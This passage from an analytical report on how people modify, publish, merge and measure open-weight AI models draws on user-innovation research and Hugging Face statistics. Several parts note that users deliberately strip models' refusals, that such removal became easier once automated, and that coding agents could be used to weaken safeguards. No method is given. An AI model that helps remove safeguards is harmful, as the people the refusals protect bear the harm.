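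A developer that publishes weights gives up all of these controls. Modifiers are then limited only by their own data, skill and hardware, and hardware is a serious limit for the largest models. At two bytes per parameter, Inkling's weights take up about 2 terabytes, far more than a desktop machine can hold in memory. Axios reports that Thinking Machines put the full weights on Hugging Face and also offered fine-tuning of the same model through Tinker. Someone whose Tinker job Thinking Machines refused could take the weights elsewhere, but would need either a cluster of servers or another host with looser rules. Screening by hosts can therefore still hold back people with little money and few contacts when the open model is very large, but it has almost no effect when the model fits on a laptop.

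### Users who changed their own security software

The closest historical case of users altering a product's security functions is Apache, an open-source program that delivers web pages to visitors. As with published weights, anyone could read and rewrite the code, so the maker set no limits on changes. Nikolaus Franke and von Hippel surveyed webmasters about Apache's security features. Von Hippel reports that their needs differed very widely and that many would have paid a great deal to get exactly what they wanted. Of 131 technically skilled webmasters, the 25 who had modified the software to fit their needs better were significantly more satisfied than the others.

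The finding that webmasters' needs differed probably carries over to AI safeguards. Webmasters couldn't agree on what a secure server should do, and a single refusal policy is likewise unlikely to suit a toxicology laboratory, a primary school and a crime novelist. However, about four in five of the skilled webmasters in the study left the security features alone, even though they had the code and knew how to change it.

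The satisfaction result is harder to interpret, because a survey taken at one time can't establish that modifying the software made people happier with it. More skilled webmasters might get more out of any software. People may also overrate their own work. In an experiment by Franke and Frank Piller, people who designed their own watch with a toolkit would pay twice as much for it as a comparison group would pay for best-selling professional designs of the same quality. The self-designed watches presumably fit each person's taste better, but pride may also explain some of the premium.

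Apache's security also differs from a model's refusals in whom it protects. A webmaster who weakens a server's security puts their own site at risk, so they have good reason to be careful. Refusals mostly protect other people. Someone who removes them may suffer none of the resulting harm, and may not believe there will be any. The Apache study is therefore good evidence that some users will change security functions to suit themselves, but poor evidence that they will do so responsibly.

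### What cheaper tools do to the number of modifiers

Toolkits increase user innovation by making it cheaper and quicker, as von Hippel argues. Suppose 1,000 organizations could use a specialized model. Twenty of them would gain more than $8,000 from it, and 200 would gain more than $1,000. If the cost of making one falls from $8,000 to $1,000, the number of modifiers rises from 20 to 200.

The 180 newcomers have less at stake than the original 20, so they are more likely to give up if the first attempt disappoints. They are also likely to be less skilled, since the effort of acquiring skill was part of what had kept them out. So the average modifier becomes less skilled and less persistent, even though the skilled and persistent ones are still there. But faster retries make persistence less necessary, because ten attempts require less patience if each one takes an hour instead of a week.

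Tools lower some costs much more than others. Computing is cheaper when customers share it, and The Decoder reports that Tinker uses adapters partly so that several training runs can share hardware. But the imaginary hospital that spent 100 hours at $80 an hour on its old patient records would still have to prepare the data and check the results. If those tasks took 60 of the 100 hours, a toolkit that eliminated all the other work would reduce the bill from $8,000 to $4,800, and better training software couldn't reduce it further.

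Public data are consistent with a growing and more amateur population of users. Hugging Face (2026) reports that in 2025 its users nearly doubled to 13 million and its models nearly doubled to more than 2 million. Developers with no company or institution behind them accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. These figures can't isolate the effect of tools, because better open models and general excitement about AI would have pushed them up even if the tools had stayed the same.

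Interviews by Kang and colleagues with 19 creators of image models give a better idea of who the newcomers are. Eight were engineers, computer scientists or computer science students. The others included a hair designer who had made a model for Afro hair textures and a physiotherapist who had made one for educational materials. These two are close to what toolkit theory predicts, people with specialized knowledge of a need and no obvious background in machine learning. The researchers recruited only people who had already released a model, so the interviews don't show how many others tried and stopped.

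There is less evidence on persistence. Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. But this measures attention to individual models, and someone who drops one after six weeks may have moved to a newer one.

### Why more modifiers doesn't mean more novelty

A toolkit makes some designs much easier than others, and most users will choose the easier ones. Von Hippel writes that toolkits can channel innovation into the directions they support. People using a web page with a box for uploading pictures and a button marked "train" will make many models of characters and visual styles. Of the 19 creators Kang and colleagues interviewed, seven had made models for some form of anime. The sample is small, but it illustrates how the number of derivatives can grow much faster than the number of different kinds.

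Toolkits built from general-purpose parts constrain their users less. According to Thinking Machines, early users of Tinker included a Princeton group training models to prove theorems, a Stanford chemistry group, and a Berkeley group testing its own training method. At least some of these expert teams could probably have done the work without Tinker, but more slowly. Low-level tools like this save experts time without determining what they build, so these tools are more likely to help with something new.

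The options that popular toolkits offer are a good guide to what most derivatives will look like, but they are of little use for predicting what lead users will do, since lead users by definition want things the market doesn't yet offer. These options also change. Once somebody packages a difficult modification as a simple tool, people who could never have worked it out themselves can repeat it. Removing safeguards, for example, became more common after people automated it.

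### AI agents as modifiers

Tinker's building blocks are ordinary Python commands, so coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) can use tools like it on a person's behalf. An agent can format data, choose settings, fix errors, compare versions of the model on a test, and upload the best one with a model card. It can therefore do most of the technical work that toolkits had left to the user, and some of the data preparation that toolkits had barely helped with.

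Agents help less with working out what the user wants. Von Hippel describes a finance chief who, before spreadsheets, asked an assistant for an analysis and waited hours or days for it. She quickly saw some of its implications and asked for further analyses to explore them. With a spreadsheet, she could try ideas herself in minutes, and she noticed patterns that would have meant nothing to the assistant. An agent puts an assistant between the user and the work again. It is far faster than the human assistant, but it can still pass over a result that the user would have recognized as important.

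Agents should therefore have their largest effect on modifications that a program can score without a person. Examples include compressing a model while preserving its test results and tuning one to write code that passes a set of checks. Deliberately weakening safeguards may be another, since refusals are fairly easy to detect. Tuning a model to match a law firm's house style or write a convincing villain is much harder to automate, because somebody has to read the drafts.

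An agent that runs on its developer's servers can decline to help with a harmful modification, and the developer can monitor how people use it. This restores a little of the control lost by publishing weights, but only over people who choose that agent. Someone can instead run an agent built on an open-weight model, with no outside filter.

Agents also weaken the link between the number of derivatives and the number of people who want them. One account using an agent could publish hundreds of variants in a week, and the hub would record the account but not who or what made them. If uploads of one kind of derivative jumped, a forecaster would need to know how many people were using those derivatives before concluding that demand had grown.

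## Why modifiers publish their work, and how others merge it

Someone who fine-tunes a model can keep it private. Publishing it takes extra work, usually earns nothing and may help a rival. Even so, *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) counted 505,277 active language models from 90,351 contributors on Hugging Face at the end of 2025. Anyone who forecasts from this record needs to know why people publish, because it leaves out the models people chose to keep private.

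### What counts as free revealing

By von Hippel's definition, innovators freely reveal something when they voluntarily give up all intellectual property rights in it and give everyone equal access. Recipients may still have to spend money, for instance on hardware, as long as the innovator doesn't profit from that spending.

A bank that describes its fine-tuned model at a conference has disclosed the model but not freely revealed it, because nobody else can run it. An open license lets others run and change a model, but the author keeps the copyright and can attach conditions, so von Hippel treats open-source software as close to free revealing rather than a pure case. Marketing can motivate any of these choices. A consultancy that publishes an adapter to attract clients has still given it away, but if it publishes a weak version and sells a good one, it has given away only the weak one.

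Most published derivatives fall short of the strict definition. Many inherit license terms from the model they started from. Their makers usually don't release the training data, so others can typically run and alter the models but can't reproduce them. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face in which 14% had disclosed training datasets and 32% had a specified license.

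### Why giving it away can make sense

Von Hippel argues that innovators should compare publishing with what they could realistically gain by other means, which is often very little. He is responding to economists' long-held assumption that innovators lose out whenever others learn how an innovation works. Edwin Mansfield's study of 100 American firms found that the details of a new product or process generally leaked within about a year. In a survey of 650 research executives, only those in chemicals and pharmaceuticals thought patents worked well.

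Imitators also rarely need an exact copy. Karim Lakhani and von Hippel asked people who answered technical questions on Apache help sites how many others they thought knew the answer. Of the 67 occasional helpers, 61% thought many others did. When several people know roughly the same thing, how long it stays secret depends on who has the least to lose by publishing it.

The owner of a fine-tuned model can keep its weights secret on a locked server, perhaps for more than a year, but a competitor with the same base model and similar examples can often train a similar model. Secrecy therefore does very little to protect an adapter for an anime style, but it can protect an insurer's model trained on twenty years of its own claims, because nobody else has those claims.

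Modifiers also have less to lose by publishing when the people who benefit aren't rivals. Nikolaus Franke and Sonali Shah studied four communities of sports enthusiasts and found that innovators generally shared their equipment designs for free. They were less willing to do so in the two communities whose members competed seriously with each other.

People who publish their work can gain a good deal from doing so. In 1812 Richard Trevithick let anyone use his new high-pressure steam engine without charge. Engineers at Cornwall's mines improved the design and published their results in a monthly journal, founded by a group of mine managers to spread good practice, so each mine could learn from the others' experiments. In *Horizontal innovation networks* (2007), von Hippel also lists reputation and the chance that one's own design becomes the standard, and cites the economist Robert Allen's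 argument that an innovation may suit its inventor's circumstances so well that imitators gain less from it. Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel (2003), in *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers*, modeled such incentives with game theory and found that revealing an innovation benefits the innovator under realistic conditions.

### The private-collective model

If one of the four hypothetical hospitals with old patient records had published its $8,000 adapter, the other three would have saved a total of $24,000. But each hospital would do best by waiting for another to pay for an adapter and publish it first.

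Economists have two standard accounts of why innovators invest. In the private investment model, people invest because patents, copyright or secrecy will let them profit, and society tolerates restricted access in return. In the collective action model, contributors produce something that everyone can use, but they are hard to recruit because people who contribute nothing get the same benefit. Neither account explains why thousands of programmers write open-source code at their own expense and give it away.

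Von Hippel and Georg von Krogh proposed a private-collective model that changes one assumption in each account. They argue that revealing privately funded work need not reduce the innovator's profit and may increase it. They also argue that contributors get private benefits that free riders don't get, such as enjoyment, learning and a product that fits their own needs.

Kang and colleagues interviewed 19 adults in the United States who create image models, and these interviews offer a way to check both assumptions. The researchers found participants through model marketplaces, social media and referrals, and spoke to each for 75 to 90 minutes. Seventeen had other full-time jobs and made models as a hobby. The other two were freelancers who built custom models for clients.

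The assumption that people lose little by revealing their work is only partly right for this group. Most of the hobbyists had no income from their models to lose, but nine of the 19 worried that other creators would take attention away from them. Two had noticed people building models with similar concepts on top of theirs. When creators publish to gain an audience, people who copy them compete for that audience, much as in the more competitive sports.

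The evidence is better for the assumption that contributors gain more than free riders. Twelve of the creators used feedback from their communities to refine their models, and one said about 50 people helped him find errors. The same thing happens with language models. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. They used software to sort 52,518 posts by topic, and one researcher then coded 134 posts and 2,270 comments by hand.

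Members often posted something useful but unfinished, such as a dataset with no model or a compressed model with no test results, and others supplied what was missing. In one case, a member published a fine-tuned model and its training method but couldn't afford to train other sizes. Volunteers donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and also shared them in compressed formats. However, the researchers picked the posts with the most comments, so they would have missed most of the contributions that nobody answered.

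Creators can get this kind of help without sharing their work publicly. Six of the 19 image-model creators shared only in private channels with people they trusted, where they could get criticism with less fear of being copied. The private-collective model explains sharing in general better than it explains sharing with strangers.

Creators want public credit, which private sharing can't provide. Some hoped to use attribution labels, which tell viewers which model made an image, as a kind of brand. But credit depends on people looking up where a model came from. Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Someone whose adapter is two generations back in a popular model's ancestry will probably get little recognition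 for it.

### Platform rules and community norms

Image-model marketplaces forbid some kinds of models, such as those that make sexual images of minors. Twelve of the 19 creators agreed that platforms must ban models capable of serious harm. The other seven had reservations about strict rules, mainly because they couldn't be sure their own models were safe. They hadn't trained the models they started from and couldn't control how people used the results. One creator had found people using his model to make pornography, which he opposed. Another, who made soccer memes, thought a ban on depicting real people was too restrictive. A third said that "ethics are boring" and that audiences wanted offensive images.

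Creators tended to take the rules of their own small communities more seriously. Those rules mostly concerned credit and copying, and a community could expel a member for replicating someone else's model. One participant's account suggests that the same communities did little about models that could produce explicit harm unless the harm affected a member. Creators also wrote more in their documentation about permitted uses and credit than about how they had trained the model.

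Members of r/LocalLLaMA also worried little about misuse. They argued that bad actors would exist with or without open models, and many valued being free to remove a model's restrictions for uses such as horror fiction or erotic role-play. Neither study measured how common these views are. Still, a developer shouldn't expect community norms to protect outsiders, since the norms that members enforce mostly protect other members.

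The image-model creators wanted platforms to give concrete examples of acceptable training data, to warn them before changing the rules, and to help them trace what others did with their models. Several wanted one license that every platform would recognize, and some wanted legal ownership of their derivatives. Three were concerned that if ownership meant reusing a model required complicated approval, people might share less and newcomers would have less to learn from.

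### Merging other people's models

Others can merge a model without its training data, as long as its weights are published. According to *Model Merging* (2026), the open-source community mostly merges separate fine-tunes of the same base model. In its example, merging a model that writes code with one that speaks Japanese can produce a model that codes in Japanese.

Suppose two strangers have published such models, both fine-tuned from the same base. A third person writes a recipe, a short text file that lists the two parents and a method for combining them. *LLMTailor* (2026) describes how MergeKit, a popular merging program, uses the recipe. The program loads both parents, matches their tables of weights by name, and combines each pair by the chosen method, such as the task arithmetic that Ilharco and colleagues described. It then saves the result as a new model that ordinary software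 can load.

The person then asks the merged model some programming questions in Japanese. If the code works but the explanations switch to English, they can give the Japanese parent more weight and run the recipe again. They upload the version they like best, ideally listing both parents on its page, and a redistributor may quantize it for smaller machines. By then the model contains work by at least four parties who may never have spoken to each other: the base model's developer, the two people who fine-tuned it and the person who merged the results.

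Each new derivative of a base model gives others more to merge. Ten compatible fine-tunes make 45 possible pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. A modifier who hopes to merge therefore has a reason to choose a base that already has many derivatives, and whatever they publish makes that base slightly more attractive to others. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 52 of the 4,121 models it analyzed (1.26%) accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes. This feedback would produce such a pattern, but so would a few models being much better than the rest.

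Publishers seem to care more than other users about what a model is built on. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 48.8% of publishers called disclosure of the base model critical when choosing a model, compared with 25.0% of people who use models in software. People also use models that have been modified more than once. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face went to such models.

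Merging became common within a few years. Ilharco and colleagues published their method in 2022, and Meta's first LLaMA model gave hobbyists a capable shared base in early 2023. MergeKit, from the company Arcee, then made merging available to people who couldn't have programmed it themselves. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that merged models reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models by test scores.

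*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, 2025) tested merges of fine-tunes whose purposes overlapped or conflicted, as they often do when the fine-tunes come from people working separately. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably improved on the base model. Newer methods, including some designed to reduce interference between the merged models, typically brought no notable gain. This is consistent with the leaderboard results, because if thousands of people try merges and upload their best ones, a few will rank highly even when most attempts fail. Some of these will have scored well on the particular tests by luck.

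By 2026, merging had spread beyond hobbyists. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an industry paper on merging models for different languages to cut training and maintenance costs. Merging was also routine among image-model creators. One told Kang and colleagues that the marketplace she used had no "authentic" models, because every model came from others. She tested other people's models before merging them because she had occasionally come across harmful ones. Some creators also asked a model's makers for permission before building on it.

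### What never gets published

The Australian libraries shared 22 of their 39 modifications, or 56%. They did not share the rest because they had no convenient place to do so or thought nobody else would be interested, not to protect intellectual property. Model hubs have since provided a convenient place, but a clinic may still assume that nobody else wants an adapter for its own abbreviations.

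Companies have stronger reasons for holding back. Joachim Henkel studied manufacturers that built their products on a shared version of the Linux operating system. They published improvements to the shared software but delayed publishing much of the code for their own equipment. By analogy, a firm might contribute a fix to a public training library but keep private the model it trained with that library. A model may also repeat parts of its training data, so a hospital willing to share its adapter may not be allowed to.

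Paid work is hard to see for similar reasons. The interview study included two freelancers, and Lee and colleagues found many r/LocalLLaMA members selling fine-tuned models or installing private systems for businesses. A client that pays for a custom model has little reason to post it on a hub.

Criminal services should be even less visible. Someone who sells access to a model for fraud would lose customers by publishing the weights, and a public page would attract attention from the hub and the police. The seller would get none of the usual rewards for publishing, except perhaps a reputation under a false name. Researchers couldn't work out how many modified models exist from advertisements for these services either, because a seller could be reselling someone else's model with a few hidden instructions.

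Creators who release their work may still not appear on Hugging Face, the largest hub. Only six of the 19 image-model creators listed it among the places where they shared models, so a count there would have missed the other 13. Six listed only private channels on Discord, a chat service. A Hugging Face count would probably miss a smaller share of language-model creators, who have fewer specialized marketplaces.

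These gaps matter more because some kinds of modification are more likely to go unpublished than others. Suppose people make 1,000 fine-tunes for role-play and 1,000 for company paperwork, and publish 60% of the role-play models but only 2% of the paperwork ones. The hub will then have 600 role-play models and 20 for paperwork, a ratio of 30 to 1 instead of the true 1 to 1. A forecaster who projects from those uploads may predict the next year's uploads very well and still be badly wrong about what people do with the model. Uploads are a better guide to future merges, because people can merge someone else's fine-tune only if they can download it.

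Surveys could help estimate how often modifiers publish their work, but they have gaps too. Ajibode and colleagues invited 697 model publishers and 1,838 model users to take part in a survey, and about 7% of the publishers and 5% of the users responded. They found these people through public GitHub profiles, so they couldn't reach anyone who keeps all their work private.

Publication rates can also change. One creator told Kang and colleagues that the community was very sensitive to new policies and took them personally. If a hub banned a category of models and their makers moved to private channels, uploads would fall even if people kept making just as many models.

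## Which modifications spread

Most published models go almost unused, so a list of uploads is a poor guide to which modifications matter. Researchers and companies use four other quantities as evidence of spread, and often confuse them. The first is the number of derivatives, or models made from a given model. The second is the number of downloads, or requests for a model's files. The third is the number of further derivatives, or models made from a derivative, which shows whether other modifiers have adopted a change. The fourth is actual use, or the work people do with a model, which outsiders can't observe when the model runs on a private machine.

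The choice of measure can change which models seem to be winning:

| Measure | Period | Leader | Leader's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New derivatives of language models | February 2026 | Qwen | 69% | *The ATOM Report* |
| Downloads of language models, counting every request | November 2023 to March 2026 | Qwen | 46% | *The ATOM Report* |
| Downloads of models less than a year old, counting each user once a day per model | August 2024 to August 2025 | LM Studio's community account | 16.4% | *Economies of Open Intelligence* |
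| Text processed by open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | DeepSeek | 31.1% | *The ATOM Report* |

LM Studio is a program for running models on a personal computer, and its community account mostly republishes other developers' models in formats the program can open. DeepSeek came second in that ranking with 9.6%, and Qwen had 4.6%. The rows cover different periods and kinds of model, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the differences are large enough to matter.

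OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to companies that host models, comes closest to measuring actual use. A large model that Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2% of OpenRouter's open-model traffic by January, without a matching rise in downloads. A host can download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Meta's Llama models had dropped to zero recorded traffic on OpenRouter by August 2025, yet they remained second in total downloads and still accounted for 11% of new derivatives in February 2026. OpenRouter supplied data on only the ten most-used open models each month, so Llama may still have had some traffic. *Economies of Open Intelligence* warns that OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users, and that its figures favor models with no other paid host.

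### Counting derivatives

Totals can differ widely even when sources use the same measure. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen. At about the same time, Alibaba said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000.

Both numbers could be right. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that about 113,000 models used Qwen as a base in early 2026, but more than 200,000 repositories carried a Qwen tag. If the number of tagged repositories then grew at the same rate as the number of derivatives, it would have reached about 268,000 by August, which is not far from Alibaba's figure. Alibaba may also have included other websites, as it did for downloads. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, reports about 2.045 billion downloads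 on Hugging Face in 2026 and more than 3 billion across all platforms. It describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total, while Fortune describes it as a six-month total.

*The ATOM Report* uses a much narrower definition of a derivative. It counts only models that are based on one of about 1,500 language models it tracks and have more than five lifetime downloads, and it leaves out copies converted to run on personal computers. This suits studies of what people fine-tune, but it excludes a lot of what they run. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary hardware. If Hugging Face's total includes all of these, they make up 19% of Qwen's derivatives. Filters can also miss spam, which made up most of a jump in Qwen derivatives in June 2024.

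Hugging Face found that Qwen gained roughly 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. That pace seems to have continued, since the total had passed 170,000 by November 30, when Hugging Face published its fall report. AI agents may have uploaded some of these derivatives. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) reports that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories in September. Repositories include datasets and applications as well as models, so the share for derivatives could be higher or lower.

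### Counting downloads

Hugging Face's public download counter includes requests from automated tests. For example, certain tests for vLLM, a program for serving language models, download OPT-125M every time they run, although hardly anyone uses this small, outdated model for anything else.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* uses Hugging Face's internal records, which count at most one download per user, per model, per day. It found 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, excluding models with fewer than 200 downloads. The AI Wire reports that the public counter recorded 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that other software can compare their meanings. That is about 70% of the paper's five-year total for all models, yet all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has only 5,156 likes.

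For its main results, *Economies of Open Intelligence* also excludes downloads of any model more than a year old, on the grounds that software fetches many old models without anyone really using them. This rule suits a developer who wants to predict the first year after a release, but it would miss an old model that people found a new use for.

Download counts also depend on who gets credit. If someone downloads a quantized copy of Llama from a redistributor, the download could count toward the redistributor or toward Meta. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts downloads both ways. To credit the original developer, it traces each model back through its listed parents to one with no known parent. If a merged model lists several parents, it follows only the first, so the others get no credit. Crediting the original is better for learning whose work people depend on, but crediting the copy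 is better for learning which version people are running and whether its safeguards are intact.

### Small models and convenient formats

Small models get most of the downloads. According to 华尔街见闻, models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face among models of known size, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Components such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 make up much of the small-model total, but *The ATOM Report* excludes them and still finds that language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters get about 75% of downloads. A third of all downloads go to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

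Small models are cheaper to run and easier to build into other software. They are also the easiest to run at home, without a host's filters. Many people use large models through hosts, so these figures understate how much people use large models.

Copies in convenient formats also spread widely. *Economies of Open Intelligence* ranks the most-downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and at least four of the top ten have names that mark them as repackaged or converted copies. Original developers make few of these copies. Qwen published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models, according to The AI Wire, and redistributors and other users made the rest. The number of repositories labeled as GGUF rose 464% in seven months of 2026, compared with 16% for those labeled for Transformers, Hugging Face's standard software library. Better labeling might explain some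 of the rise.

Likes are a poor substitute for any of these measures. Only one model is in both the 25 most-downloaded and the 25 most-liked, and none of the 25 most-downloaded is from 2026. Hugging Face lists 13 of the most-downloaded as created in 2022. Some are probably older, because the site began recording creation dates in March 2022 and gave every earlier model that month's date, according to Laufer and colleagues.

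### Popular bases don't stay popular

Modifiers concentrate on a few base models, but their favorites change quickly. In *The ATOM Report*'s data, Mistral, a French company, supplied the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta peaked at 44% in August 2024. Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Chinese models overall rose from 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while European models fell from a peak of 58% to 4%.

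Companies build on Chinese models too. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise adapted from Chinese ones. Hugging Face attributes Qwen's popularity to regular releases, a wide range of sizes and a permissive license. An American developer who studies only how people modified earlier American models would therefore miss much of the relevant evidence.

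*Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of model downloads before late 2022, and the top 100 developers had over 90%. Downloads then spread across many more developers, including people with no listed affiliation. In 2025 they began to concentrate again, partly because of DeepSeek and Qwen.

Since small models nearly always beat large ones on downloads, *The ATOM Report* proposes a score that compares models of similar size at the same age:

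relative adoption = D / C₁₀

A model's score is its total downloads a given number of days after release, divided by the tenth-highest total among leading models of similar size at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, and the tenth-highest total was about 500,000, so it scored 4.8. OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20 after 180 days.

A model's score after one week can differ greatly from its score after three months. MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.16 after seven days to 0.78 after 90, while Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose from 1.64 to 9.55 over the same period. These are only two models, but they suggest that developers should track a release for at least three months before judging how widely it has spread.

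### Which derivatives have derivatives

Laufer and colleagues built family trees for 1.86 million models, using the parent models that uploaders had named. The ten largest families followed S-shaped curves, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then leveling off. Products and ideas often spread this way, but the curve is much easier to recognize afterwards than to forecast while growth is still under way.

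Most of the growth came from many people modifying the same model rather than from long chains of modification. The records contain 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, and about 119.8 million pairs of siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent). By these totals, the average fine-tune has roughly 1,250 siblings, because so many share a few very popular parents.

Some fine-tunes are built on other fine-tunes. The same data include 40,922 grandparent-grandchild links. Each fine-tune in this part of the study has only one parent, so about 21% of those with a known parent descend from another fine-tune. About 6% go back at least one generation further, and a few families run to nearly 40 generations. But 21% is too high as a measure of how often people build on a stranger's work, because developers often list their own base model as the parent of their instruction-tuned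 model. Anyone who fine-tunes the instruction-tuned model then appears to be in the second generation.

Laufer and colleagues found that adapters and quantized copies are far less likely than fine-tunes to have other models built from them. A quantized copy can still reach many people, but a fine-tune can affect people both directly and through later models that inherit its changes, including any damage to its safety training.

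Merged models are rarer, but Horwitz and colleagues found that merged language models often became more popular than their parents in a documented part of Hugging Face containing about 63,000 models. They also had 30% more influence, measured by the downloads of their descendants, than siblings that weren't merged. The researchers note that merging may not be the cause, because people tend to merge models that already work well and may publish only their best attempts.

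The same map shows that the way users modify image models also changes over time and differs between kinds of model. About half of the derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early image generator, used adapters, while nearly all derivatives of newer generators such as Flux did. Users mostly modified image classifiers through full fine-tuning. Fewer than 0.15% of the vision models on the map were quantized, but a quantized version of Flux had many downloads, perhaps because Flux is large enough to be worth compressing.

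### Why siblings resemble each other

Laufer and colleagues also compared models' metadata, the structured information on their pages, such as license, language, task and tags. They scored every term on each page, giving rare terms more weight, and measured how closely the scores of two pages matched. Models from the same family were more alike than randomly paired models. Less obviously, siblings were more alike than a parent and its child.

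Random changes wouldn't normally produce this result. Suppose that a child model has probability m of differing from its parent in some trait. The chance that parent and child match is 1 − m. If every child that changes adopts the same new value, the chance that two siblings match is

(1 − m)² + m²

If each child model changes a trait with probability m = 0.8, and every change is to the same new value, a child matches its parent 20% of the time and a sibling 68% of the time. If the changed children instead choose at random among ten new values, siblings match only about 10% of the time. So siblings can be more alike than parent and child when changes are common and mostly go in the same direction. With a single new value, this happens when more than half of the children change.

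This suggests that people who have never met change a model's page in similar ways, which is encouraging for forecasting, but it doesn't show that they want similar things. Licenses change in about 15% of cases and tasks in 23%, too rarely on average for either trait to explain the pattern. Shared tags might explain more of it. Siblings' metadata lists the same parent, while the parent's own metadata doesn't, so siblings could look alike for that reason alone. Model cards gave similar results, but people who use the same training software often get the same automatically written text.

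The study also measured what uploaders wrote about their models, not how the models behave, so two sibling models could have identical pages even if one refuses to help with a crime and the other doesn't.

### Licenses, languages and documentation

Some of the changes, such as those to licenses, have a clear direction. Laufer and colleagues compared the licenses of parent and child models in 320,065 cases and found that 14.98%, or about 48,000, had different ones. They then looked for an order of the 20 most common licenses that would put each one before those it tended to change into. The best order accounted for 84% of the changes, far more than the roughly half expected if changes had no consistent direction.

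The licenses mostly became less restrictive. Google's license for its Gemma models requires people to pass on its terms with any derivative and forbids certain uses, including sexual content. When derivatives of Gemma had a different license, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. Some of these changes may breach the original terms. The researchers think that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of legal action, but some uploaders may also choose a familiar license without checking the parent's. A developer therefore can't rely on every later user seeing its terms.

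Listed languages also changed consistently. Large base models usually list many languages, while their derivatives tend to list only one or a few, most often English. Among models that list any language, over 75% include English and 4.4% include Chinese. The drift toward English continued even as more Chinese models appeared. A derivative that lists only English may still understand other languages, because the uploader may have listed only the language of the new training data.

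Documentation shrinks as models are modified. A parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have a card with a phrase such as "automatically generated." A safety warning on the original model's page may therefore be missing by the second or third generation, when the model has also changed the most. The original developers are disclosing less as well. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

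### Recovering missing parents

All of these family trees leave out models whose uploaders didn't name a parent, which make up more than 70% of the models on Hugging Face. Some of these models have no parent, but others are derivatives that a developer tracking its own model would want to find. Researchers have therefore begun to work out ancestry from the weights.

Many existing methods can tell that two models are related but not which came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a third model from the same family. If a model's weights were a position on a map, the parent might be at (0, 0) and its two children at (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at a right angle, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the other child are 45 degrees apart, so the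 cosine is 0.71. To decide which of two models is the parent, the method calculates this cosine from each and picks the model with the lower value. The same geometry applies to real models, which have billions of dimensions.

The researchers tested 176 language models in 16 families. Given a parent and child, the method identified the parent 95.3% of the time. A variant that compared only the main directions of change found the original model in all 16 families. Distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs was harder, with an accuracy of 82.4% when both kinds of pair were weighted equally. The full language-model test took about eight hours on one graphics card.

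The method can fail when siblings have changed in similar ways or when one has barely changed at all. If ρ is the cosine between two children's changes, and λ is the size of the first child's change divided by the size of the second's, the method can tell the parent from the first child only when

ρ < λ / 2

For two children that have changed by equal amounts, ρ only has to be below 0.5. But if the first has changed a tenth as much as the second, ρ has to be below 0.05. A very light fine-tune could therefore be hard to place, even if it removed something important.

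The test was also easier than the problem on a real hub. It began with models already sorted into families, although an earlier method sorted the same models fairly well, finding 91.25% of true relatives with few false matches. The families included fine-tuned models and models trained on human preferences or similar feedback, but no merges or quantized copies. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from Hugging Face's records, so the method hasn't been tested in the same way on models whose uploaders hid or forgot their origins.

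A more complete family tree could also help predict how untested models behave. Horwitz and colleagues studied about 17,500 models related to Mistral 7B, only 300 of which had scores on a test of truthfulness. They estimated each missing score by averaging the scores of the model's nearest relatives, and found that this worked surprisingly well. A developer could test a sample of its model's descendants for refusals and estimate the rest in the same way. The estimates would be least reliable for models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals, because those models could behave very differently from their closest relatives.

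## Deliberate removal of safeguards

More than a thousand accounts on Hugging Face have published language models whose refusals they deliberately removed, and other accounts have converted those models to formats that run on ordinary computers. Researchers who study user innovation usually assume that makers welcome, or at least don't mind, what users do, but some study users whom the maker would like to stop.

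### Outlaw innovation

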